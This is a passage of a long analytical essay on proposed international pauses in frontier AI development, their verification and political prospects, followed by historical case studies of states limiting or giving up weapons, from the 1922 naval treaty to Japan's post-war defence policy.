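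A pause would slow this progress, since researchers need training runs to test their ideas. Anyone who cheated and matched Astra would have only what everyone else was already using. But a ten-year pause looks plausible only if states limit research as well as chips. *Is a pause enforceable?* asks whether every such policy has a breakdown point, at which training runs become too small for governments to catch.

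Limits on research are harder to check than limits on hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors review the code for training runs and use software to scan models' activity for signs of forbidden research. Neither method can find new algorithms that a state develops on secret chips. Barnett sees some hope in how few people can advance the frontier, because a government would struggle to recruit many of them without anyone noticing. That advantage will shrink as AI does more of the research.

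Barnett considers a dangerous model that already exists the most serious threat to an agreement. Training one might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no state could prove that it had deleted every copy. He therefore considers the creation of such a model, like progress in algorithms, almost impossible to reverse. His definition of a dangerous model includes one that can substantially help to develop a more harmful successor. Frontier laboratories already rely on coding agents, so it is unclear how much time is left before a model meets that definition.

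### Cheating and the time to respond

Even good inspection helps little if it comes too late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. The agreement holds only while each country has enough time to respond to a secret advance by the other. If both sides keep adding compute during the pause, that time gets shorter even though neither has broken the rules.

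Suppose that at the start of the pause a cheat would need 12 months to gain a decisive lead, and its rival would need five months to notice and catch up. If the cheat's available compute doubled every year and its work sped up in proportion, then two years into the pause it would need only three months, and the rival would be too late. An agreement that froze the number of training chips would avoid much of this problem. This is a strong argument for the hardwired pause over agreements that limit only what existing data centres do.

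States could also detect cheating sooner. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that the United States and China place inspectors in each other's AI companies, with access to the buildings, work records and internal messages. This would need no new technology. *Who Can Say No?* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each other's inspectors onto their missile sites in 1987. But inspectors who read an AI company's messages would learn how to make better models, whereas a missile inspector can count missiles without learning how to build them.

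Critics also doubt that treaties change much. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the non-proliferation treaty, and gives American security guarantees most of the credit for stopping others. This is reason to doubt that a treaty would work without power behind it. The hardwired pause does have power behind it, because a country that refused to join could lose access to lithography machines and other supplies.

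### Concentrated power and delayed benefits

Whoever gained control of a joint laboratory with the world's only frontier models would be extremely powerful. Katzke and Futerman's warning about a coup applies here too, even though several governments would be in charge. An agency that only inspects would be less dangerous because it would have no models to misuse. Shared keys spread power further, but a majority of keyholders could still use them against a minority. A pause could also strengthen the companies that are already ahead, which Eichengreen and colleagues warn could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them.

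People would also have to wait for the benefits of better AI, such as new medical treatments. Eichengreen and colleagues reply that slowing AI is the purpose of a pause. They would still allow some training in internationally governed scientific centres, where researchers must declare their work. The centres would preserve some of the benefits, but they would also keep training chips and expertise available to anyone who wanted to restart the race. How much delay is acceptable depends on how likely a disaster is without a pause.

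Compute left unused under an agreement could also lead to very rapid advances when a pause ends, warns the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this for a single laboratory. In its scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total hazard while the laboratory waits and subtracts 0.201 afterwards. A pause that begins after about month 13 does more harm than good, because the laboratory by then holds a more dangerous model. The result assumes that danger rises in proportion to the speed of progress. If it rises faster, catching up quickly afterwards could cancel the benefit of the pause.

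### How far governments have gone

No government has agreed to anything close to these plans. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 political leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and the European Commission. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not endorse it.

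Under the statement's proposals, companies would test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments would coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members would explore a new institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring governments together when AI reaches certain capabilities. Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The statement is not binding and does not specify these capabilities.

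InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. Stubb wants the United States and China to join later, and he left the form of the institution open to avoid putting off governments wary of the UN. The institution, if ever built, could provide the inspections that joint restraint needs, but the statement includes no request for any country to give up any capability.

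Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He would prefer the European Union and the United States to enforce existing laws and hold developers liable, according to Cash's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Enforcement would be faster but would not reach Chinese developers that stay out of both markets.

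The United States and China have started their own talks. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, which the US officially calls the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. The next exchange is due by November. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share.

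Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He thought the country was leading China by at least a year and said he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A channel for incidents could still help prevent a war over a misunderstanding, but joint restraint would need the openness that Trump rejected.

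The two presidents met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reported no major breakthrough. Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place as a separate meeting.

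Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, to stop Chinese companies from using them through data centres in other countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips. Trump suggested in an interview that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He was treating chips as a way to keep America's lead, whereas a joint pause would require both countries to limit themselves.

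IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use the dialogue to develop guidelines for rapid advances in AI and to prepare ways to verify compliance. Governments could do much of this before agreeing to any limit, for example by testing methods for checking what a data centre's chips are doing. If they wait until they want a pause, they may have to spend its first years developing ways to enforce it.

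## What happened to states that gave up or limited weapons

States gave up or limited weapons several times in the twentieth century, sometimes under inspection and sometimes on trust, with different results. Japan signed the 1922 treaty limiting battleships and later attacked the United States and Britain, which had also signed it. Ukraine surrendered its Soviet warheads, and Russia later invaded it. Sweden gave up its pursuit of a nuclear bomb and has not been at war since. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and cut its nuclear arsenal in 1991, and came to no known harm from either decision.

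### The battleship treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning battleships that their taxpayers did not want to pay for. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It limited capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that most admirals still considered decisive. The treaty text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The powers also scrapped many finished and half-built ships and, with a few exceptions, agreed not to start new ones for ten years.

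The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited Japan's capital ship tonnage to 60% of America's, though the Japanese navy had wanted 70%. According to Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons*, naval leaders in Tokyo gave way because they expected to lose a building race against American industry. In return, writes the historian Roger Dingman for the U.S. Naval Institute, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. An American fleet on its way to fight Japan would therefore have no strong base in the western Pacific. Britain and Japan also gave up their alliance, which the Americans distrusted.

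The treaty had no inspectors. Governments only had to tell each other which capital ships and aircraft carriers they were replacing, how large each new ship was, and when they began building it. *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, found no sign that the negotiators of any interwar naval treaty even considered a control agency. Governments still scrapped their ships as agreed. It probably helped that a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide.

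The same study compares this with the Versailles treaty, under which Allied inspectors supervised Germany's disarmament. The inspectors could find violations but could not make Germany correct them. They had to pass complaints to a conference of ambassadors, whose last resort was to recommend occupying German territory. Britain often thought that too harsh for the offence. Across the interwar agreements, the study found little relation between how closely states were inspected and how well they complied. It mattered more whether a state had negotiated the terms or had to accept them after losing a war.

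Naval competition moved to ships that the treaty hardly restricted. Navies could build any number of smaller warships of up to 10,000 tons each, with guns of up to 8 inches. According to the historian Sadao Asada, whom Costlow quotes, Japan led in designing such heavy cruisers and intended them as substitutes for battleships. The treaty also let each power convert two capital ships into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) describes how the United States converted the Lexington and Saratoga, and Japan the Akagi and Kaga. The limits on battleships thus helped create the carrier fleets that fought the Pacific war.

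A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to limit cruisers, but another in London in 1930 succeeded. The London treaty allowed Japan almost 70% as much tonnage as the United States in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60% in heavy cruisers. By then many Japanese officers saw the ratios as an insult. In *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (1993), Asada traces the growing opposition within the navy during the 1920s. Prime Minister Hamaguchi had to ask the emperor for support to get the treaty accepted, and a gunman shot him weeks after it was approved.

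Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and then demanded naval equality with Britain and the United States. It formally renounced the Washington Naval Treaty on 29 December 1934, according to EBSCO's *Japan Renounces Disarmament Treaties*. The treaty could end no earlier than the end of 1936, and the deadline for giving notice to end it then was two days away. One country's notice ended the treaty for all five, so the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

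Costlow thinks the treaty made war more likely. He quotes a historian who found that American naval building did not keep pace with Japan's between 1921 and 1938, and that this restraint may have tempted Japan into a race. In a September 1941 paper, the Japanese government warned that the American navy would be stronger than Japan's after the following autumn. Japan attacked that December, partly as a preventive war, and Costlow blames the treaty and slow American rearmament for giving it the opportunity.

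But the limits had lapsed almost five years before the attack, and for years the American fleet had been smaller than the treaty allowed because Congress chose not to pay for more ships. The ban on fortifying islands is easier to blame. Samuel Eliot Morison, an admiral who wrote a widely read history of the US Navy in the war, thought it had left Guam and the Philippines defenceless.

Dingman reports that historians now generally credit the naval treaties with reducing tension and saving money in the 1920s, under conditions that no longer held in the 1930s. Some Japanese historians think Japan would have done better to keep to them. The navy minister who negotiated the Washington treaty saw an advantage for Japan in its warship ratio, which also restrained two countries with far more industry.

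### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would stop developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Both superpowers had advanced programmes by the late 1960s, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009). The American programme had a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air testing site in Utah.

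Nixon gave up biological weapons even though secret field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. American planners probably feared that poorer countries would use them as a cheap answer to nuclear weapons, and Nixon wanted to give the impression that they had little military value. He was also under heavy criticism for the use of herbicides in Vietnam. The United States could still deter an attack with its large nuclear arsenal.

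The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to other countries but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union joined as one of the three countries that keep the treaty's official copies. Hoffman (2012) recounts in *Dead Hand* that Soviet leaders then secretly broke the treaty and expanded their research. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

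The American decision did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme and allowed the United States to show that its own had ended.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) argues that the lack of a formal verification system allowed states to cheat and made the convention harder to strengthen. It concludes that an AI agreement would need reliable ways to detect violations, such as on-site inspections and access to code and data centres.

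Training a frontier model is harder to hide than making biological weapons, because it currently takes a very large data centre, while a germ laboratory can be small and look like a vaccine plant. However, undetected cheating on AI limits could be more dangerous. Nuclear weapons still protected the United States during twenty years of Soviet cheating on the biological weapons ban, but they might not protect a state whose rival secretly used AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

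### The nuclear cuts of 1991

As the Soviet Union fell apart in the autumn of 1991, President George H. W. Bush worried about who would control its nuclear weapons, according to the George H. W. Bush Presidential Library. On 27 September he announced large cuts to the American nuclear arsenal without waiting for a treaty, and challenged the Soviet Union to do the same. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) calls this approach "unilateral-reciprocal".

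Most of the cuts were to tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons meant for the battlefield. Bush ordered the destruction of all the land-based ones and removed those at sea from deployment. He also took the strategic bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert and cancelled several new weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (2011).

Bush told Gorbachev and other leaders of his plans before the speech, though too late for detailed consultation. Koch describes Gorbachev's first reaction as cautious but positive. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days after the speech, and thousands of weapons eventually went out of service, according to Klotz, Koch and Miller (2011) in *Unfinished Business*.

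Gorbachev promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of tactical missiles. He also promised to store the tactical weapons from ships and most submarines, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. Bush and Yeltsin each announced further steps in January 1992, one day apart. The American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, which Koch says was the largest reduction in so short a time in the country's history.

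Corin notes in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that these promises were not legally binding and nobody could verify them. That made them quick to announce but later disputes hard to settle. American officials have since said that Russia did not carry out everything it promised, particularly for its ground forces. Russia has never published a full count of its tactical weapons, so outsiders cannot check. Costlow also suspects that the 2010 limits on long-range weapons encouraged Russia to build more tactical and intermediate-range ones. Bush's pledge, for its part, implicitly allowed the United States to return tactical weapons to its ships in a crisis.

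Both governments had good reasons to make the cuts. Soviet forces were leaving central Europe, so the United States had little use for nuclear artillery in Germany, and Moscow wanted scattered warheads back in secure storage. Each side also kept thousands of long-range weapons, so neither risked its survival if the other cheated. The cuts are good evidence that a first move can start a rapid exchange of concessions, but weaker evidence that a state will respond by giving up something it badly wants.

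### Sweden's unfinished bomb

Sweden planned to build nuclear weapons early in the Cold War (Jonter 2019, *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*). It was neutral and close to the Soviet Union, and it had no ally obliged to defend it. Supporters of the plan thought a few small nuclear weapons could destroy an invasion force as it gathered or crossed the Baltic. Sweden's leaders came close to going ahead in the 1960s, according to the Wilson Center's *The Key to Nuclear Restraint*.

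Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 1968, when it signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By then it could have produced weapons within a few years. Jonter's *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945–1968* lists several reasons for the decision, including public opposition, American pressure and a growing international norm against new nuclear states. The plans for a bomb also conflicted with civilian nuclear power, since the United States sold reactor fuel cheaply but only for peaceful use. Many officers had also turned against the bomb because it would have taken money from aircraft and other conventional forces. Jonter notes that signing the treaty ended more than twenty years of weapons research.

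Under the treaty, international inspectors could check that Sweden was not diverting nuclear material to weapons. No treaty obliged anyone to defend Sweden, but its government had secretly prepared to receive Western military help in a war, as an official Swedish commission confirmed in 1994. Soviet planners could not rule out that NATO would come to Sweden's aid, especially since NATO would have needed Swedish territory and airspace to defend Norway.

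The Soviet Union never attacked Sweden. An informal guarantee may have deterred it, or it may have had no wish to invade. But it showed Sweden little respect. In 1981 a Soviet submarine ran aground near the Karlskrona naval base, and Swedish investigators concluded that it probably carried nuclear weapons.

Sweden also kept reactors and trained engineers, and could in theory have restarted the programme. Doing so would have been harder in 2020 than in 1970, because specialists had retired or moved to other work.

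After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, an unwritten guarantee no longer seemed enough to Sweden. It gave up its long policy of staying out of alliances and joined NATO in March 2024, 56 years after it had stopped work on nuclear weapons. Some Swedes now doubt American nuclear protection too. Writing in The Spectator, Johan Wennstrom wants to revive the 1960s programme and thinks a consensus is forming on the need for some other nuclear guarantee. He is an advocate, but his argument shows that Sweden's restraint depended partly on confidence in other countries' protection.

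### Ukraine's inherited warheads

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles with over 1,800 warheads on its territory, and about 2,600 tactical nuclear weapons, according to Euromaidan Press (2014). This was the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. Some Ukrainian politicians wanted to keep at least part of it as protection against Russia, but by 1996 Ukraine had transferred all the warheads to Russia.

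In return for Ukraine giving up its nuclear weapons, Russia, Britain and the United States promised in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 to respect its independence and borders and not to use or threaten force against it (Giacomo 2022, *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*). They also promised to consult if anyone questioned these commitments, and to go to the UN Security Council if Ukraine became the victim of nuclear aggression (The Gaze, *Ukraine Had Nuclear Weapons. And No One Can Deny It*).

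The Budapest Memorandum did not oblige anyone to fight for Ukraine, and Russia can veto the Security Council's decisions. Russia took Crimea in 2014 and launched its full-scale invasion in 2022. *Budapest Memorandum Myths*, from Stanford University's CISAC, calls Russia's actions a gross violation of the memorandum but rejects the claim that Britain and the United States broke their word by not going to war. The memorandum had no penalty strong enough to deter Russia, and Western governments had deliberately promised less than they would have in an alliance.

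People who ask whether Ukraine should have kept its nuclear weapons often use "control" to mean either custody of the weapons or the ability to use them. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who helped negotiate the Budapest Memorandum, says in RBC-Ukraine's *Trump's special envoy sparked controversy with statement about Budapest Memorandum* that Ukraine had sole custody of the warheads in storage. But the German Marshall Fund's *Ukraine Was Right to Give Up its Nuclear Weapons* explains that electronic locks protected most of the weapons and that only Moscow could release them.

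Andreas Umland, cited by E-International Relations, thinks Ukraine could have made at least part of the arsenal work and would now be a much-feared nuclear power. CISAC calls the idea of an independent Ukrainian arsenal a myth. Ukraine would have had to get around the locks or rebuild the warheads, find its own guidance technology, and then maintain everything. Fabian Hoffmann, a defence researcher at the University of Oslo, told the Kyiv Independent that storage alone would have been expensive and that Ukraine risked becoming an outcast like Iran or North Korea.

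Ukraine had no working nuclear arsenal in 1994 and no safe way to get one, though a working arsenal might well have deterred Russia in 2014 or 2022. Umland may be right that Ukrainian engineers could have solved the technical problems in time, but until they did, Ukraine would have been poor and isolated, with weapons it could not fire and a neighbour that had every reason to stop the work. If Ukraine made a mistake, it may have been accepting such weak assurances rather than giving up the warheads.

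### Comparing the five

| | Verification | Protector | Ability to rebuild | Value of the weapon to its owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Notices of new ships, no inspectors | None by treaty | Very high for the United States, lower for Japan | High |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | None | Own nuclear weapons | High | Low for a nuclear power |
| Nuclear cuts, 1991 | None | Own long-range weapons | High | Low by then |
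| Sweden, 1968 | International inspectors | Informal Western help, NATO from 2024 | A few years at first, longer later | Disputed |
| Ukraine, 1994 | Russia received the warheads | None, only assurances | Low | Low at first, perhaps high later |

These five cases cannot show how often restraint works, because historians write about them for their importance or drama. Other examples would change the conclusion. South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs around 1990 and nobody invaded it, but Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 and rebels with NATO air support overthrew its ruler eight years later. *Disarmament in Perspective* warns that the interwar treaties alone offer a precedent for almost any argument. Nobody can know how the Pacific war would have gone without the naval treaty, or how the war in Ukraine would have gone if Ukraine had possessed nuclear weapons.

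How easily a state's disarmament could be verified had little to do with whether that state ended up safe. Ukraine's disarmament was the easiest to confirm, because its main adversary received the warheads, yet Ukraine suffered most. Inspectors can tell a state whether its rival is keeping an agreement, but they cannot defend it if the rival attacks.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that the most thorough inspection systems for three types of nuclear treaty have had no known major failures, though weaker earlier systems did. It concludes that this gives some reason for optimism about verifying AI treaties, at least for training that needs a great deal of compute. The comparison stops working once a dangerous model exists, because a model is much easier to copy than a bomb.

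The outcomes fit better with whether each state had other protection. The United States still had nuclear weapons after 1969 and 1991, and Sweden could hope for Western help, but Ukraine had neither. Japan and West Germany also accepted military limits after 1945, under American protection. This doesn't prove that protection caused the different outcomes, since Russia's aims in Ukraine went well beyond anything the Soviet Union is known to have wanted from Sweden. It does suggest that a state without a reliable protector should be careful about giving up its only deterrent, if it has one.

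A state's ability to rebuild its weapons can persuade a rival to accept limits, but it can also prompt the rival to attack first. Japan accepted naval limits in 1922 partly because it expected to lose a building race against American shipyards. In 1941, those shipyards gave it a reason to attack before the new American ships were ready. A state that relies on being able to rebuild therefore needs to survive the months or years that rebuilding takes, an ability Sweden never had to test.

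States have mostly given up weapons they could do without. In 1935 Hitler agreed to keep the German navy at 35% of the size of Britain's, which was a small concession because Germany would have needed years to build that much anyway. The Washington treaty is the only one of the five cases in which several rivals jointly limited a weapon they all considered vital. It was in force for a little over thirteen years and, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study, failed when Japan came to value an empire more than the money the treaty saved it.

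## What economic embedding brought Japan, West Germany and others

After losing its empire in 1945, Japan grew rich by trading with the countries it had fought. West Germany did much the same, and both accepted limits on their armed forces. No state has invaded either country since, but it is hard to tell how much of that safety came from economic embedding, because both also hosted American troops and were protected by American nuclear weapons. Germany's later reliance on Russian gas is a harder test of embedding, because Germany and Russia did not share a protector.

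### Japan's bargain

American occupation officials directed the drafting of the constitution that Japan adopted in 1946. In Article 9, Japan renounced war and promised not to maintain "war potential", as *Rethinking Japan's National Defense* recounts. Once the Cold War began, the United States wanted Japan to rearm. Shigeru Yoshida, prime minister for most of 1946 to 1954, signed a security treaty in 1951 that let American forces stay. Japan founded its Self-Defense Forces in 1954, and governments have since read Article 9 as allowing only what self-defence requires.

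Scholars later called this approach the Yoshida Doctrine. *Deconstructing the ‘Yoshida Doctrine’* (Hoshiro, 2022) summarises the usual account, in which American protection let Japan keep its forces small and the money it saved helped its economy grow. Japan also looked for markets abroad, especially in Asia, and stayed out of international disputes.

Japan's economy grew by nearly 10% a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, with the American market open to its exports. Its constitutional limits on military force also helped it in dealing with Washington. Japan could answer that its constitution did not allow it to fight in Vietnam, while South Korea sent about 300,000 soldiers there over the course of the war. Schelling's point about the power to bind oneself applies here, although Japan used that power in bargaining with its protector rather than with an enemy.

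Trade gave Japan less influence over other countries. Russia still holds the islands north of Hokkaido that the Soviet Union took in 1945. When Arab producers cut oil supplies in 1973, Japan moved its Middle East policy towards theirs within weeks, despite American objections, because it got most of its oil from the region.

### Why the limits lasted

The political scientist Sun-Ki Chai, in *Entrenching the Yoshida Defense Doctrine* (1997), argues that the policy lasted because it was institutionalised. A policy can survive a change of leader if its supporters have built it into rules and organisations. Such a change is the type-shift problem that worries Patell and Guest. Japan had several limits of this kind, some much stronger than others.

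Article 9 is the hardest to change. An amendment needs two-thirds of each house of parliament and a majority in a referendum, and Japan has never amended its constitution. Governments can reinterpret the article more easily, but for decades an office of government lawyers, the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, told parliament that Japan could not fight to defend an ally. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe appointed an outsider to head the bureau in 2013, and his cabinet changed the interpretation the next year.

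Defence officials also had little power inside the government. Japan had a Defense Agency rather than a ministry until 2007, and officials on loan from the finance ministry and other departments held many of its senior posts. An ambitious head of the agency therefore depended on people whose careers were in other departments.

In 1976 Takeo Miki's cabinet limited Japan's defence spending to 1% of gross national product, a figure newspapers could easily check. The ceiling was only a cabinet decision, and Yasuhiro Nakasone's government dropped it for the 1987 budget, which slightly exceeded 1%. Spending then stayed close to 1% for another 35 years without the formal ceiling.

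In 1967, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced the three non-nuclear principles, under which Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Parliament endorsed the principles in a resolution but never made them law. Japanese and American leaders also undermined the ban on entry through secret understandings about visits by nuclear-armed ships and about bringing nuclear weapons back to Okinawa in an emergency, as a Japanese government panel confirmed in 2010. Other countries had better reason to trust the ban on production, because international inspectors checked Japan's nuclear plants under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even so, Japan has the reactors, plutonium and engineers to build a bomb.

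Institutions probably do not explain all of Japan's military restraint. Hoshiro lists other explanations from earlier research, including a public that disliked the military, a wish to leave defense to the Americans, and fear that the alliance would drag Japan into American wars. Limits that voters like and that save money are easy to keep, so Japan's institutions were not seriously tested until the country began to feel less safe.

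### Was there a doctrine at all?

Hoshiro thinks scholars invented the Yoshida Doctrine after the fact. Yoshida never announced a doctrine. The name dates from the late 1970s and became popular in the 1980s, when American politicians were accusing Japan of free riding and some Japanese scholars wanted to defend low military spending as a wise strategy.

Yoshida's record also fits the doctrine badly. He is famous for refusing American demands in early 1951 that Japan rearm, but documents released in the 1990s show that he secretly agreed to create a force of 50,000. In 1950 he had secretly sent minesweepers to the Korean War, where one sank and a Japanese man died. Military spending was over 2% of GDP under Yoshida, higher than under later prime ministers, and about half of it went towards the cost of American forces in Japan. His rivals called for rearmament in opposition but cut spending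 in office. Hoshiro concludes that American influence and tight budgets left leaders in the 1950s little choice.

If he is right, early post-war Japan was not holding back from much that it could have done. Its lack of large armed forces became restraint later, when it could afford them and still did not build them.

Hoshiro also doubts that American protection kept spending low. He compares countries between 1952 and 2000 and finds no reliable sign that American allies, or countries hosting many American troops, spent less on their armed forces. This result is weaker than it looks because his model predicts each year's spending mainly from the previous year's, so a small effect can build up over time. In one version, an alliance with the United States lowers spending by about 3% in the first year, which would eventually grow to about a third. However, the margin of error includes zero, and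 the estimate turns slightly positive with a different list of alliances. The comparison also cannot show what Japan would have spent if it had faced the Soviet Union and China alone.

His doubts that low military spending explains Japan's growth are more convincing. He credits the boom mainly to private investment, rising productivity and the movement of workers into industry. In the 1960s, low military spending helped the government run surpluses, which added to the savings companies could borrow. But Japan still spent about 1% of GDP on defence after 1990, when its economy stagnated, and South Korea and Taiwan grew quickly with large armies.

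A rough calculation also suggests that the savings were helpful but not decisive. If Japan had spent 3% of GDP on defence in the 1960s and taken the extra 2% of GDP entirely from investment, which was about a third of GDP, investment would have fallen by roughly 6%. That might have slowed the boom but would not have prevented it.

### The price of protection

In 1981 one American congressman proposed a resolution calling on Japan to spend at least 1% of its national product on defence, and another wanted Japan to pay the United States 2% as a security tax. Japan had begun paying more towards the cost of American bases in 1978. It sent no troops to the Gulf War in 1991 but contributed $13 billion and raised taxes to help pay for it, according to Hoshiro. Kuwait then left Japan out of a newspaper advertisement thanking the countries that had liberated it.

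Okinawa bears much of the burden of hosting American forces. It makes up less than 1% of Japan's land but has about 70% of the area that those forces use exclusively. Japan also had little say in American policy. In 1971 President Nixon gave Tokyo only minutes' notice before announcing that he would visit China, reversing a policy Japan had loyally supported.

The 1980s chip dispute is the closest parallel to present arguments about AI. By the middle of the decade, Japanese companies made most of the world's memory chips, giving Japan the kind of position that supporters of embedding recommend. The United States still pressed Japan into a 1986 agreement on chip prices and foreign chipmakers' access to the Japanese market. The next year it put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods because it thought Japan was not keeping the agreement.

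In *The Japan That Can Say No* (1989), the politician Shintaro Ishihara suggested that Japan could change the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States. Japan never tried this, presumably because the United States was both its protector and its largest customer. South Korean companies later took over most of the memory chip market. Forethought now proposes a similar threat involving China. A strong place in the supply chain may be worth much less to a country that depends on its main customer for defence.

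### The limits loosen

Japan began to relax its military limits under Abe, whose government issued the country's first National Security Strategy in 2013 and eased the rules on arms exports in 2014. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government decided to buy missiles that could strike enemy territory and to raise defence spending from about 1% to 2% of GDP. In April 2026 it allowed exports of lethal weapons as a general principle, including fighter jets and destroyers, according to UA.News' *Japan considers removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms transfer rules*.

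Japan's defence budget for the 2026 financial year was about 10.6 trillion yen. The government puts this at 1.9% of GDP, using GDP from 2022. Japan Today's *Japan's defense budget to reach 1.9% of GDP in fiscal 2026* reported that it is about 1.5% of the GDP expected for 2026. Japan has abandoned its old ceiling, but its spending is not as far above it as the official percentage implies.

Japan's defence spending will probably rise further. In September 2026 Japan was considering a target of 3.5% of GDP under American pressure, according to The Straits Times' *Japan eyes defence spending worth 3.5% of GDP after US pressure*. By late November officials were discussing a 56.3 trillion yen plan for the five years from 2027, less than the defence ministry wanted, according to AsiaOne's *Japan eyeing $451b five-year defence plan, below military's wishes, Asahi reports* (2026). The current five-year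 plan is worth 43 trillion. *Japan Ruling Bloc Demands Defense Spending of 70 T. Yen or More* reports that ruling-party lawmakers wanted at least 70 trillion, partly because Japan will owe 16.8 trillion in instalments on weapons it has already ordered.

Japan's government now justifies higher defence spending partly on economic grounds. Its 2026 defence white paper stresses that the investment benefits the wider economy, according to CNA's *Japan casts military buildup as path to economic prosperity* (2026). Defenders of the Yoshida Doctrine used to argue that keeping defence spending low helped the economy.

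Even the non-nuclear principles are under review. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has long disliked the ban on letting nuclear weapons into Japan. In November 2026 the government was inclined to keep all three principles but add an exception for emergencies, according to Xinhua's *Senior Japanese official calls for allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies* (2026), relaying reports by the Japanese agency Kyodo. A foreign minister told parliament in 2010 that a government might have to make such an exception, so the change would be smaller in practice than on paper. But some members of the government oppose any change, as *Japan May Consider Review of 3 Nonnuclear Principles* reported in January.

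China is Japan's largest trading partner, but this has not prevented Japan's military build-up, and Japan gives China's military expansion as a main reason for it. *Japan pushes for substantial increase in defense spending* (Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a Chinese military expert who says Japan is abandoning its purely defensive policy.

Still, Japan kept its limits in some form for about seventy years and has loosened them slowly and in public. Its neighbours had more than a decade to respond between Abe's first changes and the plans of 2026. A rival would probably have far less warning if an AI developer or a state dropped a promise about how it uses a model it has already built.

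### West Germany's two promises

West Germany limited particular weapons rather than its forces as a whole. It spent around 3% of GDP on defence during the Cold War and built one of the largest armies in Western Europe. It also hosted about 250,000 American troops on average in the 1980s, five times as many as Japan, according to Hoshiro.

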